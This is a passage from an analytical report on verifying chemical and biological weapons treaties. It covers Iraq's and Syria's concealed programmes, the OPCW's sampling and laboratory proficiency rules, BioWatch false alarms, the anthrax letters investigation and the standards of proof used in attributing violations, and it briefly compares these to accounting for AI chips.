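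On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological warfare agents, including at Al Hakam, but denied putting them into weapons. It repeated the denial on 4 August in a declaration that it called full, final and complete. Three days later Hussein Kamil, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq withdrew the declaration and blamed Kamil for hiding the truth. On 17 August it admitted that it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with the agents just before the Gulf War.

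The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) describes how, on 20 August, an Iraqi general suggested that UNSCOM's head, Rolf Ekeus, stop at a farm belonging to Kamil on his way to the airfield to leave Baghdad. Ekeus had just complained in public that Iraq had not handed over a single document. In a locked chicken house at the farm, he and his team found boxes containing more than half a million pages, mostly about nuclear work. Iraq had previously claimed to have destroyed all such documents.

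Kamil's defection therefore only partly explains Iraq's admissions. Iraq made the first one five weeks before he left, when the accounting had made its old story impossible to maintain and it hoped sanctions would end. But it continued to deny having filled any weapons until he could contradict it.

Iraq also tried to make its accounts balance. UNSCOM suspected that, in its July admission, Iraq had adjusted its past production figures to account for the missing growth medium. Iraq had already claimed to have destroyed 89 missiles when the true number was 83, to conceal that it was building its own engines. A state that knows the total it has to explain can invent entries that add up to it, which would also be a danger in accounting for AI chips. Inspectors need records that the state did not write, such as those of foreign suppliers.

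In December 1995 the United Nations reported that Iraq's admissions had confirmed what UNSCOM had long believed. Yet in January 1999 UNSCOM said it still could not present a balance for the biological programme because it had no firm figures for either side of the account (United Nations, 1999). Because Iraq had destroyed its stocks in secret, a gap could mean that weapons were hidden or that they had been destroyed, and American analysts later guessed wrongly that they were hidden.

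### Why exposure took so long

Insiders were crucial to exposing both programmes, though the two came to light in different ways. Pasechnik and Alibek could explain what the Soviet institutes were for, which satellite images could not show. Their testimony was far more useful than Curveball's later stories about Iraq, because their debriefers could question them directly and Western teams could visit some of the places they described. In Iraq's case, inspectors could press the government on its own accounts before any senior insider had defected.

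Nobody stopped the Soviet programme for 18 years, and in that sense CISSM is right that the Soviet Union cheated successfully. But Washington had suspected a violation since at least 1980, and the Carter and Reagan administrations protested to Moscow six or seven times about Sverdlovsk. They lacked evidence strong enough to persuade others, and the access to get more. Some of that evidence already existed. The pathologists' notes from 1979 survived in Sverdlovsk, and the pattern that Meselson attributed to a highway was the path of the cloud.

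Inspectors were in Iraq for more than three years before they uncovered its import of growth medium. The foreign companies that sold it had presumably known since 1988 how much they had shipped.

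## How did Syria keep chemical weapons while inspectors were at work?

Syria kept chemical weapons by leaving them out of its declaration, the account of sites and stocks that every member of the CWC must submit. OPCW inspectors verified the destruction of the chemicals and production plants that Syria declared, and reported for more than ten years that the declaration had gaps. But they needed the government's help to search the rest of a country at war, and they got it only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024.

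### What Syria declared

In August 2013 a sarin attack on Ghouta, on the edge of Damascus, killed about 1,400 people. Syria joined the CWC the next month to avert air strikes (Associated Press, 2026), under a plan that the United States and Russia had negotiated. The OPCW and the UN Security Council gave the inspectors wider powers than the convention normally does. They could visit any site that another member identified as part of the Syrian programme.

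Published counts of Syria's declared sites differ, mostly because they count different things. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2025) gives 26 locations, which contained 46 facilities. The figure of 27 sometimes given is the number of production facilities Syria declared, and it has since destroyed all of them under OPCW verification. Kimball (2026), in *Syria Pursues Plan to Complete CW Elimination*, calls the 26 locations "newly revealed", but they were on Syria's original list.

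Syria also gave up 1,308 tonnes of chemicals, according to Kimball. The last of them left the country by ship in June 2014, and other states destroyed them. Doing this during a civil war was a remarkable achievement, but some officials overstated it. John Kerry, then US Secretary of State, said in July that the deal had got 100% of the chemical weapons out of Syria, but the inspectors had verified only that the declared chemicals were gone.

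### Ten years of open questions

In 2014 the OPCW set up the Declaration Assessment Team, whose specialists compared Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons with samples, documents and interviews. They eventually recorded 26 issues. Nineteen were still unresolved in 2026, and the OPCW warned that these could involve large quantities of undeclared agents and munitions.

The team could ask questions, but Syria decided how to answer them. It amended its declaration more than a dozen times. Each amendment supplied missing information and so confirmed that the previous version had been wrong. In 2021 Syria refused a visa to the team's leading technical expert, and the formal talks stalled.

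Inspectors still had regular access to some places. They made eleven rounds of inspections at Barzah and Jamrayah, two sites of Syria's military research centre, and finished the last on 19 November 2024, less than three weeks before Assad fell. Even good inspections at these sites could not reveal bombs stored elsewhere, and the search for undeclared sites was the weakest check.

Meanwhile, the attacks continued. OPCW investigators later blamed the Syrian air force for dropping sarin on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. Al-bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) points out that the declared stock had been gone for three years by then, so Syria had either hidden some sarin or made more, and either would violate the convention. The attack was much stronger evidence of cheating than a paperwork discrepancy, which careless officials might have caused, but it gave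 inspectors little idea of where to look.

Other attacks used chlorine, which Syria could not have given up entirely because water treatment and industry depend on it. Destroying the declared stock therefore could not have prevented these attacks.

In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities behind the Ltamenah attacks and to settle the open issues. Syria did neither. In *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*, Abdulghany (2026) explains that the Council treated the use of the weapons as proof that Syria's declaration had not covered the whole programme. In April 2021 the members suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office in the organisation, a penalty no member had received before (Newsday, 2026).

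That was a mild punishment, and it came seven years after the team began logging problems. Only the Security Council could have imposed binding sanctions on Syria, and Russia, Syria's ally, had vetoed them in 2017. Others were likely to conclude that Syria was cheating, but Syria had little reason to fear the OPCW's response.

### What inspectors found after Assad fell

The new government invited the OPCW back, and in early 2025 the organisation said it needed to visit more than 100 further locations. OPCW staff reached that number by combining Syria's declaration and the assessment team's work with information from member states and the new government (Rozei, 2025, *OPCW Says More Than 100 Chemical Sites Remain in Syria*). These locations may have had some role in the programme, but were not necessarily weapons stores.

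Syria's new authorities told the OPCW that they did not know which parts of the old programme had gone undeclared. Even an honest government can therefore submit an incomplete declaration, and gaps are weaker evidence of bad faith when the officials who hid parts of the programme have fled.

By May 2026, OPCW teams had visited more than 20 locations and concluded that Syria might need to declare at least four of them, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). That is roughly one in five, but the rate could be quite different at the remaining sites, because the teams chose places by priority and some of those they visited were already on Syria's list.

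Samples from decaying barrels buried at one site contained two chemical warfare agents. At another site, near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared after Syria had reported them to the OPCW, which shows that even a cooperative government can lose evidence before inspectors secure it. The Syrian army opened an investigation into the disappearance.

The biggest discovery came in early May 2026, when a team found dozens of munitions, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents, at several undeclared locations in the northern coastal and central parts of the country. Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, said there were more than 70 rockets and aerial bombs, plus ingredients for sarin, according to a Reuters report quoted by al-bab (2026). Some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta. The bombs matched those dropped on Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun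 in 2017, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*. Izumi Nakamitsu of the UN called it a "momentous discovery", according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026).

The munitions were empty. In June Syria added them to its declaration, along with another production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents and two storage sites. In the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), a transcript of a Security Council meeting in September, the American delegate identifies them as M4000 bombs and Volcano rockets. The convention counts purpose-built munitions as chemical weapons even when they are unfilled, and according to ThePrint, they fall into its category three. The discovery showed that Syria had kept the means of delivering sarin and had lied about them, but it did not reveal a hidden stockpile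 of sarin.

In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, the first verified destruction of Syrian chemical weapons since 2014. The search continues. In early November another team found what it believed to be equipment for producing or using chemical weapons, according to *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026), a Syrian state news agency report.

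Documents may reveal more than site visits. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that Syria had handed over more than 60,000 pages by June. *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime's chemical program* (Jeles, 2026), from the state agency, put the figure at around 100,000 documents in October. Because one figure counts pages and the other documents, they don't show how fast the collection is growing.

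In July the Executive Council restored Syria's voting rights, although the 19 issues remained open. Syria was originally to recover its rights only after completing everything the Council had demanded in 2020, but in November 2025 the members changed the rule so that the Council could take progress into account. Abdulghany stresses that the decision rewards cooperation and does not accept the declaration as complete. Restoring the rights seems sensible, since Syria's new leaders could hardly have settled every question about a programme they had not run. However, Syria's full membership rights are now no evidence that it has fully accounted for its programme.

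### Was this a false negative?

Verification in Syria produced a false negative for the hidden weapons but not for the country's overall compliance. The OPCW never accepted Syria's declaration as accurate and complete, and the discoveries of 2026 proved the organisation right. But no inspector found the rockets and bombs while Assad was in power, so the OPCW missed these violations for more than a decade.

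Knowing that Syria was cheating was enough to justify suspending its rights, but removing the weapons required knowing where they were.

The OPCW did avoid the worst result, which would have been to please Russia by clearing Syria while it was still hiding rockets. At the September meeting the Russian delegate complained that the organisation could have settled the matter much earlier and had dragged it out for political reasons. But leaving the case open meant that it stayed "not proven" for a long time, and Syria and its allies could dismiss the evidence as a dispute about paperwork.

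If the inspectors had held a list of 100 suspected locations in 2015, five of which contained weapons, and had visited 20 at random, they would have had about a 68% chance of visiting at least one of the five. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that even a modest number of visits could be worthwhile with a decent list of suspected locations.

The calculation assumes that the weapons stay where they are and that inspectors recognise them. Assad's officials could have moved them as soon as they learned where a team was going, and fighting made many places dangerous to reach. Inspectors also needed other governments to share what they knew about possible sites. Any member could have requested a challenge inspection, but nobody did. One likely reason is that a search that found nothing would have helped Syria claim innocence.

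### Libya and Russia

Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, renounced chemical weapons in December 2003, and Libya joined the CWC early the next year. It declared about 25 tonnes of mustard agent, more than 3,000 empty bombs and a large quantity of precursor chemicals. Western governments presented Libya as a model for other states that might disarm.

After rebels overthrew Gaddafi in 2011, the new Libyan government told the OPCW about chemical weapons he had not declared. In January 2012, inspectors found that these were several hundred artillery shells filled with mustard agent. The shells held only a small fraction of the amount Libya had declared, but they were ready to fire, so an army could have used them more quickly than the declared agent, which was in bulk containers.

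Libya was a clearer false negative than Syria because the OPCW had not publicly raised comparable doubts about Libya's declaration. In both countries, a change of government exposed the concealment. Inspectors then did useful work by confirming what the new officials showed them.

Russia declared the world's largest stock of chemical weapons, about 40,000 tonnes. The convention's final deadline for destroying such stocks was 2012, but its members let the major possessors continue past it in return for more transparency, according to a speech by Uzumcu (2024), who headed the OPCW at the time. On 27 September 2017 the OPCW announced that Russia had destroyed everything it had declared. On 4 March 2018 someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. The poison was a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed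 and Russia had never declared. The OPCW's laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denies involvement.

The evidence that Russia's declaration was incomplete is weaker than the evidence against Libya's, because inspectors have never found an undeclared Russian stock. If Britain is right, Russia might have kept some Novichok from Soviet times or made a little more after 2017. Possession alone would not prove a violation, since the convention lets members keep small amounts of toxic agents to test antidotes and protective equipment. Chemists outside Russia had also made Novichoks, so Britain needed more than chemical analysis to show who was responsible.

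No accounting system could have prevented the attack. A measurement error of one part in 10,000 in Russia's declared stock would be 4 tonnes, while an assassin needs a few grams at most. Material accounting can limit a state's ability to fight a war with gas, which takes many tonnes, but it cannot rule out a poisoning. Treaty negotiators therefore have to decide how small a violation the checks must detect, or people will blame the inspectors for missing something they could not have found.

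### What verified destruction proves

Inspectors verify destruction by checking items against a list and confirming that each one is gone. They can do this almost perfectly, but the result covers only what is on the list. According to UN Geneva (2025), the OPCW verified in 2023 that its members had irreversibly destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. That was correct, even though Syria still had rockets in undeclared stores. A reader who missed the word "declared" would have concluded that chemical weapons no longer existed.

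Under the reference agreement, a secretariat could similarly confirm that every declared training run matched its records and still learn nothing about undeclared chips.

To show that nothing else exists, inspectors need other evidence, such as material accounting, interviews with former staff who can speak freely, and visits to places the state has not listed. Syria now allows all of this, yet Katoub told Arms Control Today that he does not believe Syria will ever have a "100-percent accurate declaration". He partly blamed Israel's air strikes on known chemical weapons sites after Assad fell, which were meant to keep the weapons from extremists. Nobody counted what the bombs destroyed, so Syria may struggle as much as Iraq did to prove that its weapons are gone.

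## Which laboratory and field methods prevent false findings?

The best methods never base a finding on a single sample, laboratory or witness. The OPCW applies this principle thoroughly to chemical samples. Biological evidence is harder to interpret because many dangerous germs also occur in nature, and even a perfect laboratory result rarely shows who carried out an attack.

### From the field to the laboratory

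Before a mission, OPCW inspectors decide how many samples they need and what kind, such as 250 grams of soil or a wipe of a surface. They fill in a form for each sample and seal the container so that nobody can open it unnoticed. Everyone who handles the sample afterwards signs for it. This chain of custody makes it hard to swap or tamper with a sample, or to claim later that someone did.

The chain of custody starts only when inspectors take charge of a sample. If a refugee hands them a spotted leaf, they have to take the refugee's word for where it came from. Suspected germ attacks raise the same problem, because the outbreak may have begun weeks before anyone asks the UN to investigate. In that case, the UN disarmament office's *Procedures for sample collection, handling, storage, transport, and analysis* advises experts to consider whether to accept earlier analyses by local authorities,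 re-test the old samples or take new ones.

The inspectors split each sample into eight portions, according to an OPCW description. They use two on site and keep five for laboratories elsewhere. The inspected state gets the last one, so it can run its own tests if it disputes the result. Sudan could not do this with the CIA's soil sample from Al-Shifa.

Inspectors analyze samples on site with an instrument that separates a mixture and breaks each component into fragments. Software compares the pattern of fragments with an OPCW database of about 5,000 chemicals. A company worried about trade secrets can insist on a restricted mode that excludes general chemical libraries, but this can make it harder to identify other chemicals in the sample.

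If the team needs more certainty, the OPCW sends portions to at least two designated laboratories, which are national laboratories that have passed its tests. Each laboratory receives three containers without being told which is which, according to *Sample Proficiency Test exercise*, a document from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. One holds the real sample. Another holds a blank of clean material, so a positive result from it points to dirty bottles, solvents or equipment. The third holds a control sample, and a positive result from it suggests that the chemical was already present in the area. Because the chemists don't know which container is which, they can't search the real sample harder than the others. Blanks run this way might have exposed any contamination in the Minnesota laboratory's yellow rain analyses.

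A second laboratory helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent. In the Al-Shifa illustration, one positive result could raise a 1% suspicion to at most 34%, but a second, independent one could raise it to 96%. If someone contaminated the soil sample before inspectors split it, both laboratories would find the same contamination, and the second result would add almost nothing.

### Testing the testers

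The OPCW tests its laboratories twice a year with environmental samples, and runs a separate series with blood, urine and similar samples. For the environmental tests, a partner laboratory adds a few relevant chemicals to soil-like or liquid samples, often with something like diesel fuel to make the chemicals harder to find. Participants have 15 days to report their findings with supporting data.

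The OPCW's proficiency tests penalize false positives more heavily than missed chemicals. Under its *Criteria for Acceptable Performance of Laboratories in Proficiency Testing* (1997), a laboratory gained a point for each chemical it correctly identified and lost one for each it missed, but it failed the whole test if it reported a single false positive. Laboratories now receive grades from A to D according to how many of the chemicals they identify, and reporting a false positive still results in an F (OPCW, 2025).

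The OPCW (2026) reported that in the test that ended in March 2026, 12 of the 25 regular participants identified all seven chemicals and nobody received an F. One laboratory named all seven correctly but got a D because it did not supply enough data to prove any of them. In a test that the OPCW (2022) evaluated, three participants failed because they reported false positives. The OPCW (2025) described a biomedical test on Novichok agents and their breakdown products in which one laboratory missed all four chemicals and reported two that were not there.

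A laboratory that makes an error must explain the cause in writing before it can take the next test. A designated laboratory that performs badly also stops receiving real samples, because its designation is temporarily suspended or withdrawn. Blum and Mamidanna (2014), who then worked at the OPCW's own laboratory, described the policy as "zero tolerance for false positives" in *Analytical chemistry and the Chemical Weapons Convention*. To meet the standard, a laboratory needs three A's, or two A's and a B, in its latest three tests. An F therefore keeps it below the standard until it has taken three more tests, which takes more than a year.

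The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 laboratories in 24 countries, and four of the laboratories are suspended. None of the 29 received an F, the grade for a false positive, between 2023 and 2025, so their poor grades came from missing chemicals or providing too little data. This is partly a selection effect, because a laboratory that reports a false positive can drop off the list. The rules also encourage chemists to leave out chemicals they are unsure of. That makes sense when a report could lead to an accusation against a state, but it means a negative result deserves less confidence than a positive one.

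The OPCW does not say publicly which laboratories worked on which case. This protects the laboratories from pressure, but outsiders have to trust the OPCW's choice of laboratories.

### What counts as an identification

The 1997 criteria call for at least two different techniques that agree. Koester, Alfaro and colleagues (2026) show why in *Highlighting the Importance of Authentic Reference Chemicals*. In a 2023 test, their team at Livermore ran an unknown chemical through the usual instrument, and the software matched it to a compound called 2-hydroxyethyl vinyl sulfone with 85% probability. When the chemists made some of that compound to compare, it came out of the instrument at a different time from the unknown and broke into different fragments, so the match was wrong.

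The unknown was a ring-shaped molecule made of the same atoms. When the chemists made this compound and ran it, its fragments matched those of the unknown, and two further techniques confirmed the identification. Yet the software again named 2-hydroxyethyl vinyl sulfone, this time with 15% probability, because an entry in the commercial database was wrong. Reporting the software's answer would have counted as a false positive, even though the laboratory's instrument was working properly. The case also shows that the "probability" a matching program prints is not the chance that the identification is right.

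Real samples can be much harder to analyze than test samples, which contain at least one part per million of each chemical. At lower levels, background noise can hide most of a chemical's fragments, and many unrelated chemicals may share the few that remain. In 2011 a group of OPCW advisers recommended adapting the World Anti-Doping Agency's rules for finding traces of drugs in urine, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Sixteenth Session of the Scientific Advisory Board* (2011). Under such rules, the chemist analyzes a known sample of the suspected substance alongside the unknown one. Both must take the same time to pass through the instrument and produce the same fragments in the same proportions, within set limits.

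*Fatal sarin poisoning in Syria 2013* (John, van der Schans and colleagues, 2017) describes an investigation that used most of these safeguards. A woman died after a suspected attack in the Syrian city of Saraqueb in April 2013, and UN investigators collected tissue from her body several weeks later. OPCW chemists escorted the samples to one laboratory in Germany and one in the Netherlands, and neither knew that the other was involved. For comparison, the laboratories also tested clean human tissue and tissue to which they had added known chemicals.

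Sarin breaks down quickly in the body, so the laboratories looked for a breakdown product and for traces of the agent attached to blood proteins, and found both. These markers could also have come from two close relatives of sarin, but the CWC controls all three equally strictly, and none of them would be in a person's body by accident. The yellow rain blood samples were much weaker evidence because the same toxins could have come from food.

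Delay can also cause a sample that correctly tested positive to test negative later. In the OPCW's *Response to the Director-General's Request to the Scientific Advisory Board* (2016), the board explains that breakdown products usually allow chemists to identify the original agent, but that traces can stick to the walls of a container until nothing is left to detect. A later negative test therefore doesn't prove the first one wrong. The board overstated the reliability of designated laboratories when it wrote that their findings "will always be scientifically accurate", since laboratories with good records can still make mistakes.

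### Present, used, and by whom

Identifying a substance in a sample shows only that it was there. Investigators need other evidence to show that someone used it as a weapon, and further evidence to show who did.

| Question | Evidence that helps | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Was a banned substance present? | Sealed samples, controls, two laboratories | Contamination, or a natural or industrial source |
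| Did someone use it as a weapon? | Victims' tissue, munitions, witnesses, the pattern of illness | Taking presence as proof of an attack |
| Who did it? | Flight records, insiders, access to the agent, a match to a known stock | Accusing whoever could have done it |

The amount of evidence needed depends on the substance. Barss (1992), in *Epidemic Field Investigation*, argues that one well-documented death, with the agent recovered, may be enough to support a charge involving a known synthetic chemical weapon. A charge involving a germ or toxin that occurs naturally in the area requires much more evidence.

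### BioWatch

BioWatch, which the US government set up in 2003 to detect germ attacks, draws air through filters in more than 30 cities. Laboratories test the filters for the DNA of a few dangerous germs, and by 2012 they had run more than seven million tests. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 149 positive results between 2003 and 2014 that were strong enough to require a response, and none came from an attack.

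Officials at the Department of Homeland Security denied that the air filter detections were false positives, because the DNA was really there. Their argument was reasonable, since the bacterium that causes tularemia, a disease of rabbits and other animals, lives in the American countryside and has harmless relatives with similar DNA. In September 2005, filters around the National Mall in Washington picked up traces of it on the weekend of a large anti-war march, and no outbreak followed. The positives were still false alarms, since officials never announced an attack.

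The alarms came about once a month. If a real attack happened once a century and BioWatch always caught it, only about one alarm in 1,200 would be real. Health officials therefore treat a positive as a reason to check hospitals, take more samples and see whether neighbouring detectors were also positive. BioWatch's chance of catching an attack is also uncertain. In 2015 the auditors found that the department lacked reliable information about what the system could detect.

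Chemists have a similar gap with toxins, which are poisons made by living things. In March 2026 the OPCW (2026) reported on only its second trial test for ricin, a toxin from castor beans, and had not yet set up an official test.

### Rules for witnesses

Witnesses can report what a filter or soil sample can't show, such as whether an aircraft flew over and who fell ill afterwards. They can also pass on rumours in good faith, especially if interviewers word their questions as though an attack happened, as they did in the yellow rain interviews.

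Barss suggests borrowing the methods doctors use to investigate ordinary epidemics. Ideally, investigators interview everyone in the affected population, whether or not they are ill. If that would take too long, they choose people at random, so that neither a local leader nor the interviewer decides who speaks. They write down which symptoms define a case before they start counting. Then they compare illness rates among people who were near the supposed attack and people who were not. If the rates are about the same, the attack probably did not cause the illness.

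Investigators also plot when each person fell ill. A single exposure to a chemical should produce a cluster of cases soon afterwards, while contaminated food or water would keep producing them. The pattern is useful because a witness who wants to help or mislead the investigators is unlikely to know what it should look like.

The interviews themselves need a few simple rules:

- Start with an open question, such as "What happened that day?", and do not mention gas, poison or a colour before the witness does.
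- Ask how the witness knows. Someone who heard about an attack from a cousin is not a second witness to it.
- Interview people separately, with an interpreter who has no stake in the result, and keep their exact words.
- Return later to the same people, and check dates and places against neighbours' accounts, weather records and hospital registers.

Meselson and Robinson also list wide consultation and critical review among the lessons of yellow rain. Investigators could have saved themselves years by asking a pollen expert or a beekeeper in 1979, though neither was an obvious source of advice on a chemical attack.

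Agreement between witnesses is much weaker evidence if they have talked to each other. Fifty people from one refugee camp who repeat the same story may amount to little more than one source.

### The anthrax letters

In autumn 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Nobody doubted that the letters contained anthrax or that the sender had meant to spread it, so the investigation focused on who had sent them.

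The FBI spent years wrongly suspecting Steven Hatfill of the 2001 anthrax attacks. He had worked at Fort Detrick, the Army's germ defence centre in Maryland, though on viruses rather than anthrax. He had also written an unpublished novel about a germ attack and taken an antibiotic that treats anthrax, among other infections. In August 2002 Attorney General John Ashcroft called him a "person of interest" on television. Agents searched his home and followed him openly, and he lost his job. The government never charged him. In 2008 it agreed to pay him about $5.8 million, and the Justice Department cleared him. The suspicious details about Hatfill were true, but a search of everyone who worked on biological defence would probably have found other people with equally suspicious ones.

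Microbiologists found four unusual mutations in the spores from the anthrax letters. The FBI collected more than 1,000 samples of the same strain from laboratories, and eight contained all four mutations. It traced all eight to one flask at Fort Detrick, kept by the scientist Bruce Ivins. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, and the FBI closed the case in 2010 after concluding that he had acted alone.

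The FBI had asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review its laboratory work. In 2011 the council's committee concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. The genetic results were consistent with the spores having come from the flask, but the same mutations might have arisen separately in another culture. If the flask was the source, someone must also have grown a new batch from it. Even a certain match would have led only to a flask that more than a hundred people had access to. The case against Ivins therefore depended on other evidence, such as his late nights in the laboratory, which no court tested. The committee did not judge whether he was guilty.

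The OPCW faces the same difficulty with chemical weapons. Its laboratories identify the agent first, and only then look for clues to its origin (OPCW, 2024). Impurities can show how someone made a chemical, or whether samples from two attacks are related. But according to the OPCW's *Chemical Forensics* (2026), investigators have had few incidents to learn from, reference data collections are small, and governments are reluctant to share sensitive information. Matching a sample to a country's stock also requires a sample of that stock, and a state that denies having a stock will not provide one.

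## Who judges an alleged violation, and by what standard of proof?

Governments judge alleged violations of the chemical and biological weapons conventions, because no court rules on them. Inspectors and laboratories supply facts, and member states decide whether those facts show a violation. Trevor Findlay, who headed a London institute that studies verification, argued in openDemocracy's *Hard proof or soft evidence* that this process has to be political, even when the science is sound. Governments may accept that a breach took place and still treat it as accidental or too small to matter. Findlay thought that doing so to protect an ally brought verification into disrepute.

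The investigators who report to these governments use several standards of proof, and the words they choose are hard to compare.

### "Reasonable grounds" at the OPCW

In Syria, the OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission determined whether someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon, and a separate Investigation and Identification Team then tried to identify who was responsible (OPCW, 2024). The identification team cannot declare that a state has violated the CWC, which is up to the member states, or that a person is guilty of a crime, which is up to the courts.

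Both teams use the standard of "reasonable grounds". In its first attribution report, on the attacks at Ltamenah, the OPCW (2020) said the evidence must be sufficient, reliable and consistent with other information, and must "allow an ordinarily prudent person to reasonably believe" that the suspect was involved. It compared this to "reasonable suspicion". The International Criminal Court issues arrest warrants on reasonable grounds but convicts only on proof beyond reasonable doubt, so an OPCW attribution has to meet roughly the court's standard for an arrest warrant.

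An investigation can gather far more evidence than that minimum requires. In January 2026 the OPCW (2026) blamed Assad's air force for dropping a chlorine cylinder near a hospital in Kafr Zeita in 2016, injuring 35 named people. The team had 53 witness statements and, for the first time, full access to Syria and to Syrian government documents. It still stated its conclusion as "reasonable grounds to believe", the same phrase it had used in cases it investigated without any access. Readers can tell from the phrase that the evidence met the standard, but not how far the evidence exceeded it.

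The team also decided to infer nothing from the Assad government's refusal to cooperate. This was cautious, since a guilty state is probably somewhat more likely to refuse. But it avoided the mistake American analysts made over Iraq, when they took missing evidence as proof of concealment.

### The joint mechanism's graded scale

From 2015 to 2017 the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism also investigated who was behind chemical attacks in Syria. Its *Third report* (2016) sets out three grades of evidence. "Overwhelming" evidence is highly convincing, "substantial" evidence is very solid, and "sufficient" evidence is credible and reliable enough to support a finding. The top two grades are hard to distinguish, and the Mechanism's main conclusions used the language of the lowest.

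The panel was more useful when it declined to reach a conclusion. It examined nine cases in 2016. It attributed two chlorine attacks to Syrian government helicopters and one mustard attack to Islamic State. It was close to a conclusion in three other cases and recommended further work on them. In the remaining three, the evidence was insufficient or contradictory.

In one of the close cases, Qmenas, the panel had established that a Syrian helicopter dropped a device but could not tell whether it held chlorine or explosives. Two months later, after more investigation, it attributed that attack as well. In another, at Kafr Zita in April 2014, the Syrian government confirmed an air strike, and neither side denied that chlorine was present. But someone had moved the remains of the supposed bomb, so the panel could not link them to the crater. It also suspected that people had brought remnants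 from elsewhere to some of the sites it examined. A panel that had to choose between guilty and innocent might have accepted such evidence.

Russia said the panel had not found "incontestable evidence" against Syria and that its conclusions rested entirely on witnesses who favoured the opposition, according to TASS. The claim about witnesses was wrong in at least one case, at Sarmin, where forensic experts found that the damage to a house matched a device falling from a great height, and other sources confirmed helicopter flights that Syria had denied. Few investigations in a war zone could produce incontestable evidence.

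The OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism's *Seventh report* (2017) blamed Syria for the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Investigators compared samples from the attack with the stock of chemicals Syria had declared and surrendered. Laboratory work showed that the sarin had most likely been made with an ingredient from that stock. The panel noted that this did not show who had released it, so it also relied on the shape of the crater, the presence of a Syrian aircraft nearby and the large number of victims. It could not completely rule out a bomb placed on the ground, but it was "confident" that Syria was responsible, although its own scale for grading evidence does not include that term.

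### American compliance reports

When the US Senate approved the CWC in 1997, it required the president to report every year on whether other members were complying. The U.S. State Department's *Condition (10)(C) Report* (2018) "certifies" that Russia and Syria were in non-compliance, but for Iran it says only that the department "cannot certify" that the country had met its obligations to declare certain activities. The two phrases put the burden of proof on different sides, because certifying a violation commits the US government to a belief that one took place, while "cannot certify" means only that Iran has not satisfied Washington. Iran is still likely to read it as an accusation. Some of the supporting information is classified, so outsiders cannot check how strong the evidence is.

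The United States also uses the verb "assesses" when it accuses Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, against Ukrainian troops, citing its own laboratory analysis and assessments by Germany and the Netherlands. In July 2025 the United States (2025) welcomed a Sudanese committee's inquiry into an American "determination" that Sudan had used chemical weapons, but in the same statement it called on Sudan to "return to compliance", which presupposed a violation.

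| Who makes the finding | Key words | What the words demand | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW teams | "Reasonable grounds" | Enough reliable evidence to persuade a prudent person | OPCW members, the UN and courts |
| Joint mechanism, 2015–17 | "Sufficient", "substantial", "overwhelming" | At least credible and reliable evidence | The UN Security Council, subject to the veto |
| US State Department | "Certifies", "cannot certify", "assesses" | The US government's own judgement, sometimes on secret evidence | The United States and any government it persuades |

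### How much proof should an accusation need?

The clearest argument about the standard of proof came from the yellow rain affair. Douglas Feith, a former Reagan administration official, told Tucker in an interview that "the world is not a courtroom" and that governments must rely on the best evidence they can get. Feith accepted that the evidence might not have been enough to "convict" the Soviet Union, but he thought it justified expressing concern publicly, because waiting for scientific proof would have endangered thousands of people. He also warned that rigid standards would let future violators go unpunished.

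Meselson and colleagues replied that US officials had treated a hypothesis as a conclusion. They said the government had skipped its usual forensic procedures and had not published later internal findings that undermined its case.

Feith and his critics were partly arguing about different things. He was defending a low threshold for speaking out, while they objected to how the government had collected and checked its evidence. Someone could agree with Feith about the threshold and still condemn the yellow rain charge, because Haig went well beyond expressing concern and did so before a second laboratory had checked the leaf sample.

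Tucker proposed two standards of proof. A government would need a "preponderance of evidence", as in a civil lawsuit, to voice concern or justify a closer look, such as a challenge inspection. It would need something close to the proof required in a criminal trial to persuade others to impose sanctions. Tucker added that any remaining doubt should come from the limits of careful work, not from sloppy work.

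He gave no numbers, but a preponderance means more than 50%, and 95% is a plausible figure for the criminal standard. An analyst who starts with a 10% suspicion needs evidence with a likelihood ratio above 9 to meet the first standard and at least 171 to meet the second. In the earlier illustration, the Al-Shifa soil sample had a ratio of at most 50, which would raise a 10% suspicion to no more than 85%. On these assumptions, the sample could have justified a request to inspect the factory but not a missile strike.

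Tucker's scheme sets no lower standard of proof for a private question than for a public charge, even though a mistaken private question does far less harm.

States have not adopted anything like Tucker's two standards. The CWC does not specify how much proof its members need before they punish one another. Members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021 after an attribution made on reasonable grounds. But Syria had also ignored a deadline to correct its declaration, which could be established without forensic evidence.

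### Challenge inspections

Under Article IX of the CWC, a member that doubts another's compliance can ask it for clarification, and the other state must answer within ten days. The first state can also request a challenge inspection without asking for clarification, even at an undeclared site. The inspected state has no right to refuse. It gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country, and must let them into the site within 108 hours of their arrival. It can insist on managed access, but if it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the concern in another way.

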